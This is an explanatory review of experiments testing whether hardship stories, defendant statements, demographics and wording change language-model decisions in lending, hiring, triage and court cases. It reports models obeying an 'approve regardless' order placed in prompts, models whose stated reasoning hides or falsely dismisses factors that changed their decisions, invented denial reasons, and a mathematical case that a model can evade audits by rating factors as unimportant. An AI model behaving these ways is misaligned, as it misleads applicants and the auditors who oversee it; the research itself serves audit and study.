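Several researchers have tested whether a moving story changes a model's decision about a person. The story made almost no difference when a written rule determined the answer, but its effect varied between models when the decision called for judgment. In some of those cases, it made the outcome worse for the person telling it.

### Nine cases and their rules

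Chun and Elkins ran the most direct test in February 2026. They wrote nine cases, three each about loans, grade appeals and emergency triage, and gave eight models the rules for deciding them. In one case, an applicant wants to refinance a mortgage. The rules require a credit score of at least 680, and the applicant has 672. The models received this file either with a story about insecure housing and personal danger or with a passage of similar length on an unrelated subject, such as a botanical garden. The right answer was a denial both times. In a third version, the positive control, the score rose to 700, so the right answer was approval.

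The stories came in three levels of emotional intensity, and in both polished and broken prose. One of the most intense includes the line "I feel desperate and ashamed to write this". The models tested were GPT-5 Mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek V3, Grok 4.1 Fast, Qwen3-32B, Mistral-7B and two Llama models. Most were small or cheap even at the time.

Across 20 runs of each version, the story lowered approvals by 0.1 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −1.7 to +1.4. In triage, approval means giving the patient priority. The most intense stories had no more effect than the mildest. The decision flipped in 194 of 6,734 matched pairs, 88 toward approval and 106 away from it. Mistral-7B seemed to approve slightly less often with the story, but it also failed more often to return a usable answer with the neutral passage, which could explain the difference.

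The models had evidently processed the stories. The answer form included a list of facts the model had ignored, and in 54% of the answers to files with a story, that list included something emotional. In a side experiment, DeepSeek R1, whose reasoning users can read, mentioned the story in its reasoning and dismissed it as irrelevant every time.

The models passed the positive control 82.2% of the time. Four of the loan and triage cases had pass rates of at least 97%. Most failures came from two grade appeals, where the pass rates were 44% and 55%, so it is less impressive that the story did not change the models' decisions in those cases.

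### Without the instruction to ignore the story

The main prompts included an instruction to ignore anything marked inadmissible, and the rules explicitly excluded hardship stories. Chun and Elkins removed the instruction and the exclusion in separate sets of runs. They also tested five new immigration cases and stronger stories written by Claude Sonnet 4.5.

| Version | Change in approvals with the story, in points | 95% interval |
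|---|---|---|
| Main experiment | −0.1 | −1.7 to +1.4 |
| No instruction to ignore the story, but a rule against hardship stories | +1.0 | −2.5 to +4.6 |
| No rule against hardship stories, and the story placed among the facts | +2.4 | −1.1 to +5.8 |
| Stronger stories | +0.6 | −3.6 to +4.8 |
| Immigration cases | +0.8 | +0.4 to +1.1 |

Chun and Elkins call all five results negligible, which they define as within 3 points of zero, but only the first and last intervals lie entirely inside that range. The other three are compatible with a story raising approvals by four points or more, which a lender might well care about.

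The paper is also unclear about which models ran without the instruction. Its main text says all eight did, but an appendix says only three open-weight models did, because OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the necessary changes to the prompt.

Another flaw, which probably matters less, is that one of the published neutral passages includes a request to apply the rules strictly, so it isn't really neutral. In the six cases where the right answer was a refusal, though, that request should have made the story look more influential than it was.

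The immigration cases involved rules such as filing deadlines and how many days an applicant had spent in the country. The story had no effect on six of the eight models. Nearly all of the 0.8-point shift came from Llama-3-8B, whose approvals rose by 6.1 points. That model passed only 45% of its positive controls, so it applied the rules badly even without a story.

No model changed its answer about a missed one-year deadline for claiming asylum, even when the applicant described torture and persecution. But US law can excuse a late application in extraordinary circumstances, including the lasting effects of violence, so an advisor that ignored such a story could overlook a valid claim. Chun and Elkins acknowledge that extreme stories can point to a legal exception, and they tried to avoid rules with many waivers.

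When the researchers put an order to approve regardless at the start of the prompt, the approval rate rose from 33.8% to 84.8%, and only Claude Haiku 4.5 resisted the order.

### What a fixed answer hides

The experiment's main limit is that a stated rule determined the answer in all nine cases. The rules called for approval or priority in three of the nine (33%), and the models' overall approval rate was about 35%. The models applied the rules almost perfectly, with or without a story, so few of these cases were close calls.

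The experiment suggests that an advisor told to apply the credit union's cutoff of 660 would reject the borrower with 652, no matter how moving his letter is. It doesn't show what the advisor would do if asked whether the borrower deserves an exception.

Chun and Elkins tested three borderline cases. In the loan case, the applicant barely met every requirement, with a credit score of exactly 680. The rules still required approval, and the models approved the loan every time. The triage case left more room for judgment because the patient was intermittently confused, but the story had no detectable effect on the models' decisions.

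The third case was an appeal from a student who had finished 40% of an assignment, under a rule requiring "substantial progress". The story raised approvals by 8.2 points overall, with an interval from −1.5 to +17.9. The increase was 50 points for Llama-3-8B and 37 for Grok 4.1 Fast. The overall increase could be chance, since it was the largest of many results and the interval includes zero. But this case is also the most like a request for an exception, so someone should repeat the test with many more appeals.

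### Are people a hundred times worse?

Chun and Elkins say that the effect of emotional stories on the models was about 100 times smaller than typical effects on people. They measure this with Cohen's *h*, which compares two proportions:

h = 2 arcsin √p₁ − 2 arcsin √p₂

The reported effect of sympathetic stories, measured by Cohen's *h*, is 0.003 for the models and 0.3 to 0.8 for people. A rise in approvals from 50% to 65% gives an *h* of about 0.3.

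The human figures come from different tasks. Some are from framing experiments, such as a famous one in which people chose between two programs for fighting a disease but didn't have to resist a plea. In that experiment, 72% picked the safer program when the researchers described the results as lives saved, and 22% picked it when the researchers described the same results as deaths.

The closest comparison is a 2006 analysis by Nancy Steblay and colleagues, which pooled 48 studies of jurors told to disregard inadmissible evidence. The evidence still influenced their verdicts, with an effect size (*h*) that Chun and Elkins put at 0.30 to 0.45. However, inadmissible evidence, such as an illegally obtained confession, is hard to disregard because it often bears on guilt, whereas a hardship story has no bearing on whether 672 meets a minimum of 680.

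Nobody has given the nine cases to people. Loan officers with a firm cutoff might reject nearly all the same applicants as the models. Chun and Elkins agree that a direct comparison is the most important next step.

### The general who said he was sorry

Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn (2016) tested professionals on a question with more room for judgment. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) describe the experiment and repeat it with GPT-4o.

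Thirty-one US federal judges decided an appeal adapted from a real war crimes case. The defendant had supplied an army that attacked civilians. The legal question was whether someone who helps an army is guilty of aiding its crimes only if he specifically directed his help toward them. Some judges received a precedent that did not require specific direction, which supported the conviction, and the others received one that required it, which supported reversal. The judges could depart from either precedent for good reason.

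The researchers also varied the defendant. In one version he was a Croat who deeply regretted the violence and later helped lead a reconciliation commission. In the other he was a Serb who showed no remorse and publicly ridiculed the court. Neither man's later conduct had any obvious bearing on the legal question.

Spamann and Klöhn later gave the case to 91 law students. Posner and Saran gave it to the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, which is now long out of date, and ran each of the four combinations 25 times. The trial judgment and precedents were too long for the model to read, so the researchers had it summarize them first. The table shows how often each group upheld the conviction. The rates are calculated from the differences Posner and Saran report.

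| Precedent | Defendant | Judges | Students | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supports conviction | Sympathetic | 40% | 91% | 100% |
| Supports conviction | Unsympathetic | 100% | 92% | 96% |
| Supports reversal | Sympathetic | 83% | 60% | 80% |
| Supports reversal | Unsympathetic | 88% | 61% | 72% |

Overall, the judges upheld the sympathetic defendant's conviction 56% of the time and the unsympathetic defendant's 93% of the time, though none of them mentioned sympathy in their written reasons. The precedent had no significant effect on their decisions. GPT-4o, by contrast, upheld 98% of convictions when the precedent supported them and 76% when it didn't, and the defendant's character made no significant difference.

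The 31 judges were split into four groups, so each of their percentages is based on roughly eight people, and nearly all the sympathy effect comes from the first row. The defendant's nationality changed along with his remorse, so the judges may have been reacting to either. In a later experiment by Daniel Klerman and Spamann, 61 judges decided which state's law should govern damages after a car accident. Neither sympathy nor the law significantly influenced those judges. Posner and Saran repeated this experiment with models too, and the models again mostly followed the law and ignored sympathy.

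### Asking the model for sympathy

Posner and Saran then tried to make GPT-4o decide more like the judges. They told it to consider how sympathetic the defendant was because "this is something that real judges often consider". Its decisions still showed no sympathy effect. In its explanations, it often acknowledged the defendant's good works after the war but dismissed them. It also stopped responding to the precedent. Two other wordings, one of which asked it to consider the defendant's regret, didn't help.

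The researchers also asked the model to predict how 25 judges would vote, and in every version of the case it predicted that 17 or 18 would vote for conviction. When they gave it a classic essay in which five fictional judges disagree about a murder case, it predicted that those judges would disagree about this appeal too. But when told to adopt each judge's philosophy, it upheld the sympathetic defendant's conviction every time.

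Only one request had a measurable effect. When GPT-4o was asked to assess the trial court's ruling as a legal scholar, it agreed with the conviction more often when the defendant was sympathetic. Posner and Saran say this made it more like the judges, but the result they describe goes in the opposite direction.

Some other models did respond to sympathy. Llama 4 Scout favored the sympathetic defendant at both randomness settings Posner and Saran tried, and GPT-4.1 did so at one of the two. Gemini 2.5 Pro was harsher toward him at one setting, and Gemini 3 Pro showed no effect at either. All the models that responded had read the full documents, so Posner and Saran suggest that the summaries given to GPT-4o left out the subtle signs of the defendant's character. But by their own account, those details appeared only in the agreed facts and the lawyers' briefs, which GPT-4o received in full.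 Chance or differences between the models seem more likely explanations.

### Is indifference to sympathy a defect?

Posner and Saran think GPT-4o's behavior counts against it as a judge. It decided as the law students did, and if that made it better than the professional judges, the students would be better than them too. They argue that experienced judges depart from rules when following them would produce a bad result, and that this keeps the law acceptable to the public. They would limit AI judges to cases where people agree that judges should apply the rules mechanically.

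Many of Posner and Saran's readers disagreed and thought the model was the better judge, since it followed the law and disregarded something irrelevant. Posner and Saran cite a study of bail in New York that supports this view. State law told judges to consider only whether a defendant would flee, but many also considered public safety and the seriousness of the crime. An algorithm predicted flight better than the judges did, and using it could have reduced jailing by 41.9% without increasing crime.

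The argument from the students is weak, because judges may be better than students at most of their job and still be worse at ignoring a likable defendant. On this legal question, GPT-4o was right to disregard what the general did after the war.

GPT-4o's failure to weigh sympathy when asked would be more worrying in an AI advisor. An employer that has decided to treat an employee's dying parent as a reason for leniency needs an advisor that will lower the penalty. But the experiment doesn't prove that GPT-4o couldn't do this, because the instruction asked it to count something irrelevant to the legal question, and a conscientious human might have refused too.

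### When remorse sounds like a confession

In *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?*, Wu (2026) had 20 models play jurors in 500 invented criminal cases. GPT-5.4 wrote the cases, and a practicing lawyer checked that they were plausible and open to argument. Each model decided every case as 12 jurors with different backgrounds and politics, once with a defendant's statement of about 15 sentences and once without. The jurors could acquit or choose a charge from a list, and a legal expert rated the severity of each charge from 0 to 15.

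The statement left the verdict unchanged in 68% to 86% of decisions, depending on the model. On average, it made verdicts less severe in five models and more severe in 15. The largest shift toward leniency was 0.55 points, in Gemini 3 Flash, and the largest toward severity was 0.59, in Qwen3.

The lawyer also rated how remorseful each statement was. Greater remorse led to less severe verdicts from the DeepSeek V4 models, the Gemini models and some GPT models. It led to more severe verdicts from Grok 4.3 and a few GPT models, apparently because they treated regret as an admission of guilt. Remorse had no clear effect in half the models. A statement's emotional force also helped defendants with some models and hurt them with others. A match between the juror's politics and the defendant's background influenced verdicts more consistently than remorse or emotional force did.

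Treating remorse as an admission isn't absurd when the question is whether someone committed a crime. But in a disciplinary case where an employee has already confessed, it would be a mistake to hold her letter of remorse against her as an admission.

Twelve Americans without legal training also decided 25 of the cases. Their verdicts became 0.29 points more severe on average after they read the statement, and they too often took remorse as evidence of guilt.

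Unlike the stories in the loan cases, these statements often contained a legal defense. In a case about a murder weapon, one defendant explained that she was protecting her family from retaliation, and a juror played by Gemini 3 Flash acquitted her for that reason, which was relevant to the case. The prompt also told the models to "especially consider the speech", and the experiment had no neutral statement of the same length for comparison. The results therefore show that models respond differently to a defendant's appeal, but not how much of the response is due to the appeal's emotional force and how much to its content.

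### Victims, famous companies and poor countries

Sympathy can also affect how a model judges someone's character. In *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (Liu, 2026), five models rated the trustworthiness and morality of a student called Lucia on a nine-point scale. A classmate borrows her iPad and either returns it intact or breaks it. Lucia's rating was between 0.5 and 1.9 points higher when the classmate broke the iPad, although the damage isn't evidence of her character. In the comparable human experiment, the increase was about 0.5. If a credit union asked its advisor to rate a borrower's character, the advisor might therefore rate him too highly because of his daughter's surgery, even allowing for any missed payments the surgery explains.

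Liu also tested the influence of prestige. When employees sued a prestigious company for discrimination, the models awarded them between 1.6 and 3.1 times as much as when they sued an ordinary one, compared with about three times in human cases. Whether an expert witness was from Yale or Ohio State affected the models much less than it affected people. These figures are rough because each came from only about ten runs, some models refused to answer, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's awards ranged from $20 million to $325 million.

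Need had a clearer effect when models had to choose between two people. In *Need or Reputation?* (AlDahoul, Abdul Karim and Tan, 2026), models played a professor receiving requests for paywalled articles, unpublished data or a CV. In a trial run with one request at a time, every model granted every request. The researchers therefore made the models choose between two requesters from different countries.

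With no rule for choosing, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 tended to choose the requester from the poorer country. This preference weakened or disappeared when the two countries had similar incomes. Two small models, from Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama families, favored richer regions regardless of income. A preference for need may be reasonable when sharing research articles, but if a lender's AI advisor had the same preference, the lender might never notice it in files judged one at a time.

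### The better advocate usually wins

A person can also influence a decision by arguing well. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, measured this with 15 appeals from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. The judges in the real cases had disagreed, so competent people could defend either answer. Four models wrote arguments for both sides, and 20 model set-ups, some using the same models, acted as judges. Each set-up saw one argument per side.

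Because the researchers assigned the advocates to sides at random, a judge unaffected by the quality of the arguments should have sided with each advocate about half the time. If two advocates won *m*₁ and *m*₂ of *n* cases against each other, the judge's persuadability was

p = |m₁ − m₂| / 2n

Averaged over all pairs of advocates, the more successful advocate won between 58% and 70% of the time, depending on the judge. When the strongest advocate was paired with the weakest, the stronger won from 63% to more than 90% of the time, again depending on the judge. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1 were less persuadable judges than DeepSeek's models.

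A good judge should be open to persuasion, since a better argument may raise a point that deserves to win. Suttle and Lillis point out that low persuadability isn't always a virtue, because a model that can't tell good arguments from bad ones will also look hard to persuade. GPT-5-nano, a small model, had one of the lowest persuadability scores when it did almost no reasoning. Still, in a close case, two applicants with the same facts could get different answers because one used a better model to write the letter.

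### Rules, discretion and the choice of model

These experiments suggest that models resist a sympathetic story when a clear rule settles the answer and are less predictable when they have discretion. Two models were tested in both the loan and jury experiments, which allows a more direct comparison. GPT-5 Mini's approvals changed by 0.7 points in the rule-bound cases, within the range of chance. As a juror, it gave a less severe verdict in 14% of decisions after the defendant spoke and a more severe one in 9%. Claude Haiku 4.5 was equally steady in the rule-bound cases, but as a juror, its verdicts were less severe in 12% of decisions after the defendant spoke and more severe in 14%.

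Discretion may not be the whole explanation, because the jurors also received new information and were invited to consider it. GPT-4o had discretion in the war crimes appeal and still ignored the defendant's character. A better experiment would give the same models the same files and stories, with a firm cutoff in one version and permission to make exceptions in the other.

Knowing who developed a model isn't enough to predict how it will respond to a sympathetic story. Gemini 3 Flash was the most lenient juror after hearing from defendants, but their statements hardly changed Gemini 3.1 Pro's average severity. If the credit union wants advice on exceptions, it should test the exact model version it plans to use, giving it applications below the cutoff and permission to approve them.

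## What tests in hiring and lending have found

Besides hardship stories and pleas, an AI advisor could be swayed by a person's sex, religion, neighborhood, career gaps and style of writing, all of which an application may reveal. Researchers have tested dozens of models for the effect of an applicant's name, but they have hardly tested the effect of mentioning a baby.

### Searching for factors nobody listed

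Arcuschin and colleagues built software that proposes and tests considerations, so it can find ones an auditor wouldn't have suspected. It looks for unverbalized factors, meaning considerations that change a model's decision but don't appear in its stated reasoning. They ran it on 1,336 résumés, 2,500 invented loan applications and 1,500 invented university applications.

The software first sorts the files into ten groups by similarity. OpenAI's o3 model reads three files from each group and suggests factors that might influence a biased reader, without seeing any of the tested model's answers. A second model writes two versions of each file that differ in one suggested factor. To test gender, for example, it might change "Neil" to "Neila" and leave the rest of the résumé alone. A third model rejects factors whose edits change something else as well. Of the 260 factors suggested for hiring,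 90 remained after this check and the removal of duplicates.

The tested model then writes out its reasoning and makes a decision for each version. The software applies McNemar's test to the pairs in which the decision flipped, with a stricter threshold because it tests so many factors. Finally, another model reads the reasoning in those pairs. If the tested model cited the factor in more than 30% of them, the software drops the factor, because its influence isn't hidden.

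To test this method, the researchers instructed one model to favor certain applicants and hide that it was doing so. The software found 34 of the 40 hidden preferences. It also correctly dropped all 40 preferences that they had told the model to state openly.

The main results exclude factors that the models cited, which removes some of the largest effects. For example, moving a candidate's address from a distant country to the employer's city raised the interview rate by 20 points in one test, and fluent English raised it by 21.5 points in another. A factor's absence from the main results therefore doesn't mean it had no effect.

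The rule for what counts as citing a factor is also too broad, because it includes dismissing the factor as irrelevant. In loan decisions, Grok 4.1 Fast often described applicants' demographics as "noted but irrelevant to financial underwriting". If demographics changed the decision anyway, the software would exclude them as an openly stated influence, even though the model's statement was false.

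### Small advantages for women and minority applicants

The seven models tested were Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1, QwQ-32B, Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 2.5 Flash and two sizes of Gemma 3. All date from 2025, and their developers have since released newer ones. The table shows how many models were influenced by each factor without mentioning it, and by how many percentage points the factor raised acceptance.

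| Task | Women over men | Minority over majority race or ethnicity | Other factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | 5 models, 2.8 to 5.1 | 5 models, 2.7 to 5.1 | Spanish: 1 model, 4.0 |
| Loans | 5 models, 1.5 to 2.8 | 2 models, 2.0 to 6.0 | Fluent English: 3 models, 2.1 to 4.8; formal tone: 2 models, 3.3 and 4.4; minority religion: 1 model, 3.7 |
| Admissions | 3 models, 2.6 to 6.0 | 4 models, 2.6 to 5.8 | None |

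In hiring, the racial effects all favored Black applicants. Across the three tasks, the software found 52 effects, and none favored men or a racial or religious majority. Several of these effects came from testing the same characteristic with slightly different edits, so the 52 are not all separate findings.

The paper reports 95% intervals that include zero for 17 of the 52 effects, but its intervals are too wide, which makes these effects look more doubtful than they should. The researchers used a formula meant for two separate groups of people, even though both versions describe the same applicant. McNemar's test is the better guide because it takes this pairing into account.

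Larger résumé audits have also found bias in favor of Black candidates. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave 14 models pairs of candidates who differed only in name. Every model released since 2024 either showed no racial gap or favored Black names by 0.4 to 3.0 points. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability* (2026) reports that 29 models, tested across 177 occupations, favored women and Black candidates but penalized disabled candidates.

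Arcuschin and colleagues suggest that safety training may have overcorrected, so that models trained not to disadvantage marginalized groups now favor them. They had no direct evidence for this and proposed comparing models before and after such training. *Monocultural Biases* (2026) reports a similar comparison of ten models. The later training made models 3.6% less likely to call back older applicants, so it didn't favor every protected group.

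The direction of the bias can also depend on what the user asks. Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026), in *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, tested models from the GPT-4 era, which are now obsolete. On average, the models were about 14% more likely to hire a woman than a man with the same résumé, yet most of them offered women slightly lower pay. An employer that uses an AI advisor for both hiring and pay decisions should test it on both.

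Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026), in *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, found that "agentic" language in job advertisements, which emphasizes drive and assertiveness, lowered the scores that models gave to women. Communal language partly reversed this effect. Arcuschin and colleagues used a single job description, for a software engineer, so their results may not apply to a freight company hiring a dispatcher.

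Some influences don't show up in a group's average score. Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring*, had Gemini 2.0 Flash score 10,800 invented freelancers against 16 projects. Gender and ethnicity had little effect on the average score, but the model weighted the same skills and experience differently depending on the group. A test that changes only the name on one standard résumé could miss that difference.

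A faulty test can also show a gap that doesn't exist. *Beyond the Name* (2026) describes comparisons in which models had to pick one of two résumés. One group appeared to win only 39% as often as the other, but the format of the comparison and the order of the résumés caused the gap.

Lenders may not count sex, race or religion for or against an applicant, so favoring women or minority applicants is as unlawful as penalizing them. The typical effect, about three percentage points, is small for any one applicant, but 100,000 applicants from the favored group would receive about 3,000 more approvals than if the same people had belonged to the other group.

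### The same debt, described two ways

The religion result in the table comes from Claude Sonnet 4, which approved applicants 3.7 percentage points more often when their files mentioned a minority religion instead of a majority one. In one pair where the decision changed, the applications differed only in a sentence about religion. The model's explanation for the rejection treated the applicant's debt-to-income ratio, the share of his income that goes to debt payments, as an insurmountable problem, while its explanation for the approval was that his creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio. Neither explanation cited religion. The model's reasoning cited religion in only 12.4% of all the cases where changing the religion changed the decision.

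In another, more disturbing pair of applications, a 55-year-old janitor with a reported income of $156,564 and a credit score of 567 wants to borrow $115,486 for a motorcycle. When the application described him as Caucasian, Claude flagged the income as far above what janitors usually earn and rejected him for suspected fraud. When it described him as African American, Claude called the same income a "strong income level" and approved the loan. Across 1,490 files, changing ethnicity had a 6.0-point effect, and the model cited ethnicity in 1.7% of the decisions that flipped.

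Any careful lender would ask how a janitor earns that much, so a reviewer who read only the rejection would find nothing wrong with it. The problem is that the model's output for the other version didn't include the same question, and in practice a loan officer sees only one version.

These examples alone don't show that religion or ethnicity changed a decision. The researchers ran each version only once, with settings that let answers vary, so a borderline application might have flipped anyway, with explanations that differed just as much. The quoted explanations show only that the model can justify either decision convincingly. The evidence that religion and ethnicity matter is the imbalance of flips across many files.

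### Grammar, Spanish and a nicer vacation

Some of the factors that Arcuschin and colleagues found aren't prohibited bases, and people can reasonably disagree about whether an advisor should weigh them.

In one application, a dental hygienist called Li Wei, who had a credit score of 584, asked for $3,064 for legal expenses. Gemma 3 12B approved the application when it was written in flawless English, and the stated reasons were a stable profession and low debts. It rejected the same request when grammatical errors were added, and the stated reason was that the credit score was too low. Fluent English raised this model's approval rate by 3.5 points overall, and language appeared in its reasoning in 1.0% of the cases where the decision changed.

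The credit union should exclude grammar from loan decisions unless its own loans show that errors predict default among borrowers with the same credit score. Even then, it should get legal advice about using a likely proxy for national origin, which is a prohibited basis, because people born abroad tend to make more grammatical errors. The Prosper study found that what borrowers write carries some information about repayment, and a carelessly written application might come from someone who is careless with bills. But Gemma had no repayment data to support counting grammar. Anyone can also now have a language model correct a letter for free, so counting errors penalizes people who don't know this or don't bother.

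Hiring is different because many jobs involve writing. A dispatcher whose messages confuse drivers can send trucks to the wrong place, so a freight company may consider how clearly applicants for that job write English, as long as it does so to judge how well they can do that part of the work. It would have less reason to penalize an applicant for a warehouse job for a misplaced comma.

QwQ-32B was 4.0 points more likely to interview candidates for a technology job when their résumés mentioned fluent Spanish, which the job didn't require. The model might value any extra language, or it might treat Spanish as a sign of ethnicity. To test these explanations, the researchers tried four languages on four other models, with 200 résumés for each language. Spanish raised interview rates by 3.5 to 5.0 points. The effects of French and German ranged from −2.5 to +2.0 points, and Mandarin had a clear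 effect on only one model. This suggests that ethnicity plays a part, but none of the effects passed the study's corrected threshold.

Formal writing raised approvals for loans but not for hiring. However, the published example changes more than formality. In the casual version, a man with a credit score of 743 wants $73,937 to "take a nice vacation" and have some great times. In the formal version, the vacation is "much-needed" and would let him and his family recharge. Either the added need or the mention of family could have helped him. If many of the other edits added similar details, the measured effect of formality is partly an effect of sympathy.

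Even when a factor deserves some weight, failing to cite it is a problem. Li Wei could have corrected her grammar if the lender had told her it mattered, but the explanation would have led her to work on her credit score instead.

### One mortgage application in two neighborhoods

A test with mortgage applications found the opposite of the loan experiment. In *Hidden in the Reasons*, Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026) started with real applications that US lenders had denied in 2023, all for homes in neighborhoods with many Black, Hispanic or Asian residents. For each one, they looked for a mostly white neighborhood in the same metropolitan area with a similar income level, which produced 8,373 matched pairs from five states.

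Four small open models decided each application twice, once as the lender had received it and once with the white neighborhood's figures for relative income and minority population. The applicant's own income, debts and loan stayed the same. The researchers analyzed three groups in each of five states, for a total of 15 combinations.

| Model | Average extra denials in minority neighborhoods, in points | Combinations with significantly more denials | Combinations with significantly more reasons per denial |
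|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.0 | 15 of 15 | 14 of 15 |
| Llama Open Finance 8B | 8.8 | 13 of 15 | 13 of 15 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 4.1 | 11 of 15 | 8 of 15 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.6 | 2 of 15 | 12 of 15 |

The largest gap was for Hispanic neighborhoods in New York, where Llama 3.1 denied 54.7% of the applications as submitted and 34.0% of the same applications with a white neighborhood's figures.

Agarwal and colleagues describe this as discrimination through a proxy, but the prompt openly stated the neighborhood's minority share as a percentage. The experiment shows how these models use that figure when a lender supplies it, but doesn't show that they would infer race from an address. The prompt also left out credit scores, so the neighborhood may have mattered more than it would in a complete file. Income levels differed slightly within the pairs, which could explain a little of the gap. The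 models are also much weaker than the ones a lender would probably choose now.

Still, it's striking that models penalized minority neighborhoods here when other models favored minority applicants in the previous experiment. Perhaps safety training makes models careful about a person's race but not about statistics on where the person lives. The two experiments can't settle this because they used different models and files. Giving the same models both kinds of cue could settle it.

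### Reasons the lender never gave

US lenders must give rejected applicants specific reasons, and mortgage lenders report those reasons using nine standard codes. The models had to choose from the same nine codes. Agarwal and colleagues compared the codes in pairs where a model denied both versions, so any difference was only in the explanation.

Mistral 7B denied the white and minority neighborhood versions of each application at nearly the same rate, but it usually gave more reasons for denying the minority versions. For Hispanic neighborhoods in New York, it cited "Other" in 51.3% of denials, compared with 7.7% for the white versions. An audit of its approval rates would have found almost no difference, yet an applicant given "Other" as a reason doesn't know what to fix or dispute.

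Some of the specific reasons the models gave for denials had no basis in the file. Llama Open Finance cited credit history in about half of its denials in some states, although the prompt contained no credit information. It did so more often for minority neighborhoods. Three of the models also cited collateral more often for those neighborhoods, even though the ratio of the loan to the home's value was the same.

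Because these were real applications, the researchers could compare each model's reasons with the lender's. They used Jaccard similarity, which divides the number of reasons that both gave by the number that either gave:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

If the lender's reasons were debt and collateral, and the model's were debt, credit history and lack of cash, they shared one reason out of four, for a score of 0.25. The models' average scores ranged from 0.21 to 0.40, which is a poor match. The test was partly unfair, though, because a model without access to credit history can only guess whether the lender cited it.

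Three of the models usually matched the lender slightly less well on the minority version, even though that was the application the lender had judged. The difference was tiny, averaging between 0.008 and 0.023, but it suggests that the models weren't simply reproducing the lenders' thinking when they added reasons for minority neighborhoods. Earlier research on lenders' records found that lenders cite collateral less often for applicants of color than for comparable white applicants. The models resembled lenders in one respect, their greater use of "Other".

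The researchers also tried three instructions against discrimination. None of them narrowed the gap in denials for all four models, and the explanations often became vaguer. Without an instruction, models cited "Other" significantly more often for minority neighborhoods in 20 of the 60 combinations of model, state and group. With an instruction to be fair and comply with the credit discrimination statute, the number rose to 35.

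### Babies, parental leave and gaps in a career

None of these audits shows how the dispatcher's baby would affect an AI advisor's advice. Models that favor women may not favor mothers, just as the employer in *Phillips* hired many women but rejected those with preschool children.

The evidence on pregnancy dates from 2023, when Veldanda and colleagues gave Claude, Bard and GPT résumés that disclosed a candidate's race, sex, politics or pregnancy, and asked whether each candidate suited a type of job. They found some bias based on pregnancy and politics but not on race or sex, according to a short summary in *Identifying and Improving Disability Bias in GPT-Based Resume Screening* (2024). Developers have replaced all three models several times since, so the result is almost no evidence about current ones.

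Newer evidence on career gaps concerns models' opinions rather than their hiring decisions. In *BiasLab*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked ten models in 12 languages whether candidates with employment gaps perform as well on the job as those without, and separately whether they perform worse. They scored the answers from −2 to +2, with positive scores favoring candidates with gaps. All ten models scored positive, from 0.34 for DeepSeek V3.2 to 1.78 for GPT-5.2. Three of them, including DeepSeek, rejected the claim that these candidates perform worse but didn't, on balance, agree that they perform equally well.

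That is mildly reassuring for parents returning to work. But the models were responding to a general statement that gave no reason for the gap, not judging a person's file, and the immigration experiment showed that a model's general answers can differ from its decisions. Guey and colleagues add that they know of no published study establishing whether people with gaps perform equally well, so the models gave confident answers to a question researchers haven't settled.

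There is very little evidence on how models treat applicants with caregiving duties, though such applicants are common. No published experiment appears to have tested current models on applications that differ only in whether they mention a baby, a period of parental leave or a year spent caring for a parent. A company that wants to know how its advisor treats these facts will have to test it.

To test whether mentioning a baby affects its decisions, a company needs at least four versions of the file: a mother's and a father's, each with either the mention of the baby or a neutral passage. The company can then see whether the baby counts against either parent and whether it counts more heavily against mothers, which the law clearly forbids.

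A test of career gaps should keep the length of the gap fixed and change the reason for it. Eighteen months away from dispatching might weaken anyone's skills, so comparing a gap with no gap would mix a possibly admissible consideration with an excluded one. If the advisor recommends a candidate who spent those months traveling but rejects her when she spent them nursing her mother, lost skills can't explain the difference.

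### Asking the model to rate its own reasons

Running these tests takes time, so a company might prefer to ask its advisor how much each fact mattered. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checked whether five Qwen and DeepSeek models could answer that question accurately.

Each model answered a question and rated the importance of every factor in it from 0 to 1. The researchers then changed each factor three times and recorded how often the answer changed. If *p* is the model's rating of a factor, D is the share of changes that altered the answer, and *m* is the number of factors, the score is

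1 − (1 / m) × Σ_j (p_j − D_j)²

A perfect set of ratings scores 1. In the researchers' invented example, a model chooses between two job candidates, one of whom arrived late. It rates the lateness 0.7, but changing that fact never alters its answer. It rates the wording of the question 0.3, but changing the wording always alters its answer. The other three ratings are nearly right, so the model scores 0.80 even though it is badly wrong about two of the five factors.

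| Type of question | Average score |
|---|---|
| Arithmetic problems | 0.965 |
| Questions about several passages | 0.783 |
| Questions involving social stereotypes | 0.709 |
| Yes-or-no questions about general knowledge | 0.458 |

These scores are worse than they look, because a model could score at least 0.75 by rating every factor 0.5, regardless of how it behaved. No rating would then be more than 0.5 from the truth. On the stereotype questions, which are the closest to decisions about people, the models scored below 0.75. They also often rated identity factors, such as race and gender, as less important than they were in the tests. The method may exaggerate the errors somewhat, because it counted an answer as changed unless the wording matched exactly. None of the questions involved a hiring or loan file.

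Reading the reasoning a model writes before it decides is more informative. Arcuschin and colleagues compared two models built from the same base, one with extra training in reasoning. In both, about 97% of the factors that significantly affected loan decisions appeared in the written reasoning often enough for the software to drop them, so a careful reader would have caught most of them. Each model still had three factors that its reasoning usually left out, which concerned race or ethnicity, gender and tone, so the extra training hadn't removed the problem.

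An auditor with little time might check only the facts that the advisor says were important. Zhang and colleagues show mathematically why this rewards silence. Suppose the model loses points when its rating differs from the test result, and the auditor is more likely to check factors with high ratings. A test based on a few changes is noisy, so even an honest rating loses points on average. If a factor truly alters half of the answers and the auditor changes it three times, an honest rating of 0.5 loses

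0.5 × (1 − 0.5) / 3 = 0.083

every time the auditor checks it. A rating of zero loses nothing, because the auditor never checks.

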